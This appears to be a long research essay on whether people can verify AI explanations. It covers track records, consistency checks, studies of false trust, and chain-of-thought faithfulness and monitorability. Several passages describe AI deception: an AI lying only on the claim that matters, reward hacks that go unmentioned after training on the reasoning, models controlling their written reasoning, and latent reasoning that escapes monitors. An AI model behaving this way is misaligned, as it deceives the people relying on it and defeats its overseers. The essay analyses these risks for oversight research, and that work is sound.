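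Rare disasters are hard to rule out even when results arrive quickly. If the new dose causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, there is a 97% chance that 300 patients will take it without a death. It would take about 30,000 patients without a death to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in 10,000. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says the reaction is impossible has an expected penalty only 0.00000001 higher than one who gives the exact risk.

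The most serious problem is that an AI can answer 300 routine questions correctly and then lie about the one claim it wants accepted. The 3/n rule doesn't protect against this, because the AI chooses when to fail, and a longer record may only make the lie more convincing. A record of correct predictions about a model's own behaviour would have the same weakness. The checker can reduce the danger by choosing at random, after the AI has answered, which answers to verify. This works if the AI can't tell important questions from routine ones and the checker can verify both kinds. A question such as whether to change the dose for every patient in the hospital will be hard to disguise as routine.

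### Good predictions from a wrong theory

An honest explainer with an excellent record of predictions may still have the wrong explanation. In the second century, Ptolemy described a universe with the Earth at rest and the planets moving on combinations of circles. Astronomers used his methods, with revisions, for about 1,400 years, and could predict eclipses with them. A Ptolemaic astronomer would have passed Goldman's test, and the novice would have been right to trust her about the next eclipse, but her success would not have shown that the Sun goes round the Earth.

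Other predictions could have revealed the problem. Ptolemy's model predicted the Moon's direction in the sky fairly well, but it also implied that the Moon's distance from the Earth changes by a factor of almost two. The Moon would then sometimes look almost twice as wide as at other times, and anyone can see that it doesn't. A correct prediction supports an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations would have predicted something else.

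In the hospital, the AI blames elderly patients' low clearance on their liver enzymes. Suppose the real cause is again an antibiotic that most of them take. Both explanations predict an average blood level of 12.5 milligrams per litre on the old dose, so even 50 accurate predictions wouldn't favour the enzyme explanation. Patients who don't take the antibiotic would provide a better test, because their average level should be 10 if the antibiotic is the cause.

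The pharmacists don't need to know the cause as long as nothing changes, because 240 milligrams is the right dose under either explanation. But if the hospital stops prescribing the antibiotic, the average level on the new dose falls to 8, and the pharmacists could not have foreseen this from the AI's good record.

### Claims that never resolve

Checkers can test some forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, or even if nobody ever will. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election, at least one of those numbers must be wrong. Someone could sell the forecaster a 60-cent ticket on each candidate that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the stated probabilities contradict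 one another.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using contradictions to find errors in models that outperform people. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player. When there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change who is winning. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a separate test, a targeted search found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did. A novice could recognize these errors, although she couldn't say which of the two evaluations was wrong.

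Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. For 11% of the pairs, the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. A prompt that made GPT-4 consider both questions together cut this to 3%, but made its answers to paraphrased questions slightly less consistent.

More consistent models tend to be more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared models' results on ten consistency checks with their Brier scores, which measure forecast error. The most predictive check tested whether the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q if P happens, equalled the chance of both. Violations had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. The check on an event and its opposite was much less useful, with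 correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Andrews and Sarkar found that their 15 models ranked in much the same order for consistency as for accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model's forecasts about ten times less consistent.

Consistency and accuracy probably correlate partly because better models do better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks the adjustment targeted, but not reliably more accurate. Yuan and colleagues had more success in 2026 by training a small model to read a group of related forecasts, along with the reasoning behind each one, and revise them together. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced contradictions by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Another language model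 without this training removed every contradiction but made the forecasts 4% less accurate.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes Dutch books as a training objective for language models. A model trained this way could learn to satisfy the checks without becoming more accurate, a risk that Paleka and colleagues had pointed out. For example, a forecaster who answers "50%" to everything passes several of their checks.

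Consistency checks therefore do little to catch a careful liar. A contradiction proves that something is wrong, but passing the checks is modest evidence at best that the answers are right. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. The pharmacists could question the AI in separate sessions, but an AI that derives every answer from the same false clearance would never contradict itself.

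### Do people use an adviser's record?

A track record protects people only if they notice it and act on it. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

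In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the fourth, it was either GPT-5 or another participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table shows how many switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Correct answers revealed? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
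|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, conversations | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 as adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, person as adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Participants relied less on an AI with a bad record when they saw the correct answers, but its record made no detectable difference when they didn't. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance. That experiment randomly assigned people to the two conditions, so the contrast doesn't depend on comparing different groups of students.

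People also made poor use of the AI's record when they had it. In the first experiment, 61% followed an AI that had just been wrong four times out of four. With only two possible answers, that record was a good reason to keep their own. Jones and colleagues had chosen a final question on which each participant felt unsure, which probably made persuasion easier. The participants also had no financial reason to get it right.

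The third experiment comes closest to testing an explainer that is reliable until it matters. In the final question, the AI always argued for the wrong answer after the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. When participants knew that the AI had been right four times, 67% of them gave up their correct answer, compared with 21% when it had a bad record. Feedback therefore protected people from an AI that had already been wrong, but made them more vulnerable to one that first misled them on the final question.

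Some participants noticed errors even without feedback. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the AI that was always wrong changed people's minds in 53% of disagreements, compared with 83% for the AI that was always right. But by the fifth conversation, the two were equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

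Participants who did recognize a bad adviser couldn't tell why it was bad. In the first experiment, they rated the AI that had always been wrong on two seven-point scales, giving it an average of 5.7 for honest mistakes and 5.9 for instructions to mislead. The distinction matters for the next prediction because honest mistakes tend to follow a pattern that people can find in the adviser's record, whereas a deceptive adviser can choose when to be wrong.

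## How well do people judge persuasive explanations they cannot verify?

The hospital's pharmacists may have no track record to consult and no time to wait for new blood tests. Then they have only the AI's narrative explanation that elderly patients' liver enzymes break the drug down slowly. Researchers have studied this situation in many experiments by showing people an AI's answer, with or without an explanation, and having them decide whether to accept it.

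The results to look for are how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Soundness depends only on the second rate. An explanation that raises both rates equally has made people more likely to accept any answer, without helping them tell right from wrong. Overall accuracy can hide this, because people who accept every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time will score 90%.

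### Faster but easier to mislead

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) describes an early experiment with an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. The AI's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims such as "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune" were true. People working alone were right 59% of the time. Those who read a ChatGPT explanation were right 74% of the time and took about a minute per claim. Those who read ten Wikipedia passages were right 73% of the time but took two and a half minutes per claim.

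The averages combine very different results for right and wrong explanations. When ChatGPT was right, people who read its explanations were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for people working alone on the same claims. When it was wrong, its readers were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people working alone and 54% for people who read the Wikipedia passages.

### An explanation or the evidence itself?

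Later experiments also found that people catch more errors when they can see the evidence. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight questions each, half of which an AI had answered wrongly. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong ones from 78% to 83%. (Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.) Adding links to sources instead of an explanation raised agreement with right answers to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68%. With both an explanation and links, agreement with wrong answers rose back to 77%. People opened a link only about a quarter of the time.

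Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only an explanation from an AI that had been told to justify the answer. People took an average of 25 seconds per answer with the explanation, 33 with the paragraphs and 46 with the article.

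The three groups' overall accuracy was similar, between 81% and 86%, but they made different mistakes. The published averages imply that people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers when they read explanations, 26% when they had the article and 19% when they had the paragraphs. Readers of explanations also accepted nearly all the right answers, while readers of the paragraphs rejected about one in six. The explanations therefore improved completeness but greatly reduced soundness. Soundness fell even though the AI sometimes ignored its instructions and explained why a wrong answer was wrong.

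### Exam problems that people could not solve

The participants in those experiments could have checked most answers if they had been given the right documents. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem, so they gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

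The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working towards an answer, and a third saw a summary of that text. The other two groups saw explanations that a second model wrote afterwards. One of these groups was given arguments for the answer, and the other was given arguments both for and against it. Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Since half the answers were wrong, accepting answers at random would give a false-trust rate of about 50%.

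| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right, and only two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The tables support a weaker conclusion. People who saw no explanation had the highest false-trust rate, 47.3%, and every kind of explanation lowered it. The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, so it also helped people tell them apart. Only the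 one-sided argument raised acceptance of both, by about 14 points for right answers and 4 for wrong ones.

The two-sided arguments did best on wrong answers, but the evidence for this is weak. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a 7-point gap between two groups could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. On problems that participants said they couldn't solve, the chain of thought had a slightly lower false-trust rate (43.9%) than the two-sided arguments (45.9%).

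People accepted about half of the wrong answers, whichever explanation they saw. That is very poor soundness, even though the model that produced those answers wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

### Arguments for and against

A two-sided explanation might help by giving readers objections they wouldn't have thought of, but how much it helps depends on the objections. In one of Palod and colleagues' examples, the AI had correctly calculated an integral. The argument against its answer was that someone could mishandle a substitution or get a sign wrong, but it cited no such mistake in the solution. A careful reader might take that vagueness as a sign that the answer was right, while a less confident reader might reject the answer.

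Si and colleagues had found both effects in 2023. Showing people arguments for both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims where that explanation was right. If those rates held generally, two-sided explanations would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than 40% of the time. The same calculation with Palod and colleagues' figures gives about 36%. The AI in their study was wrong half the time, which favoured the two-sided format.

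A hospital might still prefer it for an AI that is usually right, if accepting a wrong dose is much worse than rejecting a right one. But in these experiments, a single model wrote both arguments. A dishonest explainer could write a strong case for its answer and a weak one against it. This is one reason to have a second AI argue the opposing case, as in debate.

### Does a more persuasive account help?

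In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from a short table of facts whether a student would pass a course, or whether somebody earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

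People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. Persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect, and extremely persuasive ones had a smaller effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. None of the explanations detectably changed accuracy.

In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which may help explain why relying more on a usually correct AI did not improve accuracy. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at sensing which ones to doubt, and the explanations seem to have weakened that sense. This happened even though participants learned the correct answer after every decision.

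### Fok and Weld's thesis

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that some studies found explanations helped people use AI advice well, while others found they increased reliance on bad advice. To explain these mixed results, Fok and Weld (2023) proposed in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer.

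The main example is a maze. If an AI claims that the maze has a way out and draws the path, the path is a certificate that anyone can follow to confirm the claim. If the path runs through a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out.

Now suppose the maze has three exits and the AI claims that one is the nearest. Drawing the path to that exit doesn't help much, because the person can't compare it with the paths to the others. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. This is reasonable if the AI is honest, but a dishonest AI could draw needlessly long paths to the other two exits, and the person would have to search for shorter ones.

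Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of these, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's advice and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

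The newer experiments mostly fit the pattern that people judge AI answers better when they can check them. Marusich and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from narratives about students, which could not confirm whether a student had passed. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people given paragraphs that let them compare the AI's answer with the source caught more errors than people given explanations.

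The most important challenge comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 students each answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI got six right and four wrong. Students who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read its explanations scored 72.5%. The explanations raised agreement with the AI's right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. When the AI was wrong, they raised the share of students who found the correct answer from 27.5% to 47.5%.

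Fok and Weld had classed written explanations of logic questions as "not verifiable". Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that this classification was wrong, but they don't necessarily refute Fok and Weld's theory. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so if the explanation says that an argument assumes something, the student can reread the argument to check. This may be the kind of verification Fok and Weld had in mind.

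The theory becomes circular if researchers call an explanation verifiable whenever it turns out to help, because no experiment could then count against it. To avoid this, they would have to measure in advance how well people can check a given kind of explanation, then test whether it improves a different group's decisions. Cohen and colleagues' groups had only 20 students each, and no group answered the LSAT questions without AI, so the results can't show whether students and AI together did better than students alone.

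Cohen and colleagues also tested visual puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing shape. In one experiment, 27 people saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37% to about 50%. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. The theory might predict that explanations would help here, because people can compare a stated rule with the shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it is hard to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes. If so, people can check the rule in principle, but doing so takes too much effort for the explanation to help much.

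People also misjudge which explanations help them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions, some with a single planted error, in six formats. Participants preferred solutions that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The formats they preferred also led them to flag more correct solutions as wrong. Palod and colleagues' participants found the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time and the chains of thought 56.5% of the time, although they judged slightly better with the chains of thought.

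### When a false account costs no more than a true one

People have had some reason to trust a fluent, detailed account. Inventing details that fit together and don't conflict with known facts takes more skill and time than reporting what happened, so detailed accounts were more often true.

Suppose the pharmacists initially think a claim is as likely to be true as false. If a human consultant could give a detailed, coherent account of 80% of true claims but only 20% of false ones, hearing such an account would raise the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If an AI can give an equally good account of any claim, true or false, the probability stays at 50%, so the account is not evidence that the claim is true.

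Irons and colleagues' experiment shows how little effort it now takes to produce a false account. To get wrong answers, they used the same prompt with an added instruction to give plausible but incorrect answers, then made minor edits. One article described researchers using motion-activated cameras. The AI's false version had them using drones with thermal-imaging cameras, which is, if anything, more specific.

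*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that even GPT-3 could write deceptive explanations that changed people's beliefs for the worse. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments, with 3,996 Americans in total. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI secretly instructed to argue for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

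In the first experiment, the AI raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could be due to chance. Large shifts were more common towards the truth, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory and 7% when it argued in favour. But participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8, and said they contained more new information. A reader who relied on either impression would have leaned slightly towards the false side.

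Costello and colleagues then told the AI to use only accurate claims. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, but its arguments in favour raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 for the same model without this instruction, so much of their power had come from false statements. This suggests that looking up an AI's claims can restore some of the link between how persuasive an argument is and whether its conclusion is true, but not all of it, because the AI could still move people towards a false belief with mostly accurate claims.

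GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for the conspiracy theories. Such refusals make it harder for people to use an AI to deceive others, but they don't protect the checker from an AI that is itself trying to get a false claim accepted. Training can also unintentionally make wrong answers more convincing.

### What a rationale is good for

A rationale can still be useful if it points the checker to something she can test. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board, starting with one grain and doubling on each square. The answer is too large for most people to judge by looking at it, but it depends on the size of the board, which anybody can look up. ChatGPT had used the wrong size, and one participant who had at first accepted its answer found the mistake by checking the sources.

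Two-sided explanations can also narrow a dispute to one fact. In Si and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT argued both for and against the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. It supported the claim by repeating that he was third and opposed it by saying that he was fifth. Some readers believed the wrong side. Readers can't tell from the two arguments which rank is correct, but anyone with a table of baseball records could quickly check.

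People can sometimes spot a wrong explanation because it contradicts itself. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, an AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were more likely to reject wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In Si and colleagues' experiment, self-contradictions accounted for about 41% of the cases in which readers reached the right answer despite a wrong explanation. But only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves, and a more capable explainer would probably do so less often.

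The pharmacists should therefore test what the AI's explanation about enzymes predicts. If age is the reason for the low clearance, younger patients at the hospital should clear the drug at about the textbook rate of 2.5 litres per hour. The pharmacists can check this in their own records without understanding liver enzymes. If younger patients also average 2.0, the explanation is wrong.

Even if younger patients clear the drug faster, the real cause could be an antibiotic that many elderly patients take, so the pharmacists would also have to look at elderly patients who don't take it. A dishonest AI has no reason to suggest that second test, so someone else has to think of it.

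## Does a model's account of its reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Before the pharmacists rely on the AI for the next thirty drugs, they want to know whether it reached the dose of 240 milligrams in the way its explanation describes. They can't tell by reading the explanation more carefully, because two AIs could reach the dose differently and both write, "Clearance here averages 2.0 litres per hour, so patients need 240 milligrams every 12 hours." Suppose the first AI worked out the clearance from patient records and then calculated the dose, while the second found a doctor's note in the files suggesting 240 milligrams and chose a clearance that would lead to it. Only the first AI's explanation is faithful. If the doctor guesses wrong about the next drug, the second AI will probably repeat the mistake and support it with arithmetic that looks just as sound.

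To tell the two apart, someone has to change what the AI sees and watch what happens to its answer.

### Planting a hint

In the standard test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. They ask the same question in a fresh session, with a hint that points to another option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, they check whether its explanation mentions the professor. The faithfulness score is the share of switched answers whose explanations mention the hint.

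Models also change their answers by chance, so researchers have to repeat the question without the hint. Suppose a model switches to C in 5 of 100 repeats without the hint and 45 of 100 with it. The hint probably caused only about 40 of those 45 switches. If nine explanations mention the hint, the score is closer to 9 out of 40 than to 9 out of 45.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made such tests well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose (A) on new questions and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Biases like this lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36%.

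Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. Developers train newer *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When the models used a hint, the rate at which they mentioned it was often below 20%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reviews this work and also cites a 2026 test by Young of 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Their scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's training method predicted its score better than its size did.

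Faithfulness scores depend heavily on the test, so it would be rash to conclude that models became more faithful within a year. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the score depends on the hint itself. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines how the score also depends on the program that decides whether an explanation mentions the hint. Suppose a model writes, "The professor suggests C, but let me work it out myself", and then arrives at C. One program might count this as an admission because it mentions the professor, while a stricter one might not, because the model claims to have ignored the advice. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a model's chain of thought and its final answer can differ in faithfulness, so a reader who sees only the final answer may miss an admission.

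A low score shows that explanations leave out something that mattered. A high score is harder to interpret, because researchers can only check for influences they planted. In the hospital example, it's possible that nobody knows the doctor's note exists, so nobody would check whether the model mentions it. A model that recognizes the test could also score well by mentioning the planted hint while leaving out everything else that influenced its answer.

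### Changing the written steps

Researchers can also edit the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. Suppose someone changed the clearance in the hospital AI's reasoning from 2.0 to 2.2 halfway through. If the AI used the new number, its dose should be 264 milligrams. If it still answered 240, the written clearance probably hadn't determined the dose, although the AI might also have noticed the error and corrected it without saying so.

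*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment of this kind in which changes to the reasoning text stopped affecting the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through. The model had apparently settled on its answer by then.

### Predicting the model's other answers

An explanation is easier to test when someone uses it to predict what the model will do next. Researchers call this *counterfactual simulatability*. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a two-phase procedure. First, a predictor (a person or another model) sees a question, the model's answer and an altered question, and guesses the model's answer to the altered one. The predictor then reads the model's explanation of its first answer and guesses again. The explanation is useful to the extent that the second guesses are more accurate.

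The pharmacists could do this without knowing any correct doses. The AI attributed the low clearance to age, so they could ask what dose it would recommend if all the patients were under 40. If they guess its answers to 50 such questions and get 30 right without the explanation and 41 with it, the explanation has raised their accuracy by 22 percentage points. They should ask the altered questions in fresh sessions, because an AI that can see its earlier explanation could make its answers fit it.

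The results so far are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from two Qwen models on five predictors, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8. The original models' explanations didn't improve the predictions. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A weak checker could therefore benefit from an explanation that is too inaccurate to help a strong one. According to the paper, another group found a benefit, perhaps because it used different tasks.

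*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses the test as a training goal. Hase and Potts tell the model in its instructions that a simulator will read its reasoning and try to predict its answer to a changed question. The change may add or remove evidence or a hint. A model could do well at this by describing itself more accurately or by becoming easier to predict.

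The choice of altered questions matters as much as the score. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares several ways of writing these questions. If doctors' notes usually suggest lower doses for elderly patients, an AI that copies the notes will look as if it is responding to age. An explanation that cites age will then predict the AI's answers very well in most cases, but it will fail for an elderly patient whose doctor suggested a high dose.

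### Descriptions of a model's parts

Interpretability researchers study the inside of a model directly and score their descriptions in a similar way. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. A neuron produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text the model reads. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only this description to guess the activations on other passages. The score measured how closely the guesses followed the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a useless description.

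A wrong description can still get a high score. If a neuron responds to an antibiotic that most elderly patients take, the description "elderly patients" could score 0.9.

Even the right description covers only what makes the neuron active, and the AI may not use that neuron when it chooses a dose. To find out, researchers would have to switch the neuron off and see whether the dose changes. If it doesn't, other neurons may carry the same information. An accurate description of a single neuron can also explain very little about an answer that depends on millions of them.

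### Reasoning without writing

A model can also work out an answer internally without writing anything down. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how much models can work out this way. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of questions without letting them write any reasoning first. They also estimated how long each question would take a person with pencil, paper and a calculator. GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that would take a person three minutes. The length of question that models get right half the time has doubled roughly every year since 2019, although the uncertainty range for the doubling time is wide, from 167 to 691 days. If the trend continued, that length would reach about 25 minutes by 2030.

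In mathematics, at least, progress already looks faster than that. The UK AI Security Institute published new tests in December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Technology), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in these tests GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed about 6 minutes at most. Going from 6 to 40 is almost three doublings, although the two studies used different questions and different people, so their minutes aren't directly comparable.

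According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), much of models' ability to reason without writing out the steps comes from better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress at this stage by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link.

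Some changes to a model's design let it take more steps before it writes anything. A looped transformer, for example, runs information through the same layers several times. According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer.

Better pretraining weakens written reasoning as evidence, but developers can't easily avoid this because it is one of the main ways they make models more capable. The hospital's dose calculation takes a person less than a minute, so a current model doesn't need to write it down. The arithmetic in its explanation may record how it got the answer, or the model may have added it afterwards. Ward and colleagues measured what models could do without writing out their reasoning. They don't claim that current models hide their reasoning, and some models write it out even when they don't need to.

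### Why hard tasks may still need writing

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that chains of thought are still worth reading. Their main argument is based on how the transformer works, the design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers each time it produces a piece of text. It can feed a result from the top layer back in at the bottom only by writing text and then reading it. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack can hold must therefore use the written text as working memory.

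Korbak and colleagues distinguish this *necessity* to write from a *propensity*, the habit of writing out reasoning that the model could have done internally. Hint tests don't separate the two. Taking a professor's advice requires almost no reasoning, so a model can easily do it without a written trace. Falsifying 67 patient records so that they look natural and produce a chosen average is much harder, so an AI would be more likely to need to write out its working, and a reader might then catch the falsification.

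In practice, models' reasoning has often revealed their misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues cite chains of thought in which a model about to cheat wrote "Let's hack". *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) reports that recent incidents, such as AI systems hacking other companies, left a lot of evidence in reasoning traces and logs. Incidents that left no evidence would be missing from such a report. An earlier OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. The study scored each monitor by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it caught by the share of good behaviour it let pass, so a monitor that flagged everything would score zero.

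But Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile. Even on a hard task, the written part of the reasoning might look harmless while the incriminating part stays internal. Training could also push models away from readable language, or teach them to write reasoning that looks good.

Google has seen signs of the second problem. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run where training acted directly on the chain of thought. At the start, the model failed to mention 11.2% of its reward hacks (exploits of flaws in the scoring). By the end, this had risen to 36.4%, and signs of hacking had become 26% more common. In a comparable run where training had no access to the chain of thought, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. Penalizing suspicious reasoning may therefore hide reward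 hacking from developers without stopping it.

A model might also learn to control what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that 13 reasoning models were very bad at this. When researchers told them to avoid certain words in their chains of thought, or to use only lowercase letters, the leading models obeyed between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. In one small model, further reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, reduced this ability more than tenfold. By November, however, OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase this ability. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet.

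Korbak and colleagues accept that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without it. They recommend using monitoring only alongside other methods. Their argument that a model needs its chain of thought still holds for long enough tasks, but the results from late 2026 suggest that it applies to fewer tasks than when they wrote.

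A model's admission that something influenced its answer is much better evidence than the lack of an admission. If the hospital's AI writes that it picked a clearance to match the doctor's note, the pharmacists should take that seriously. If it doesn't mention the note, they would learn more by deleting the note and asking for the dose again.

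## Does an opposing AI help a weaker judge find the truth?

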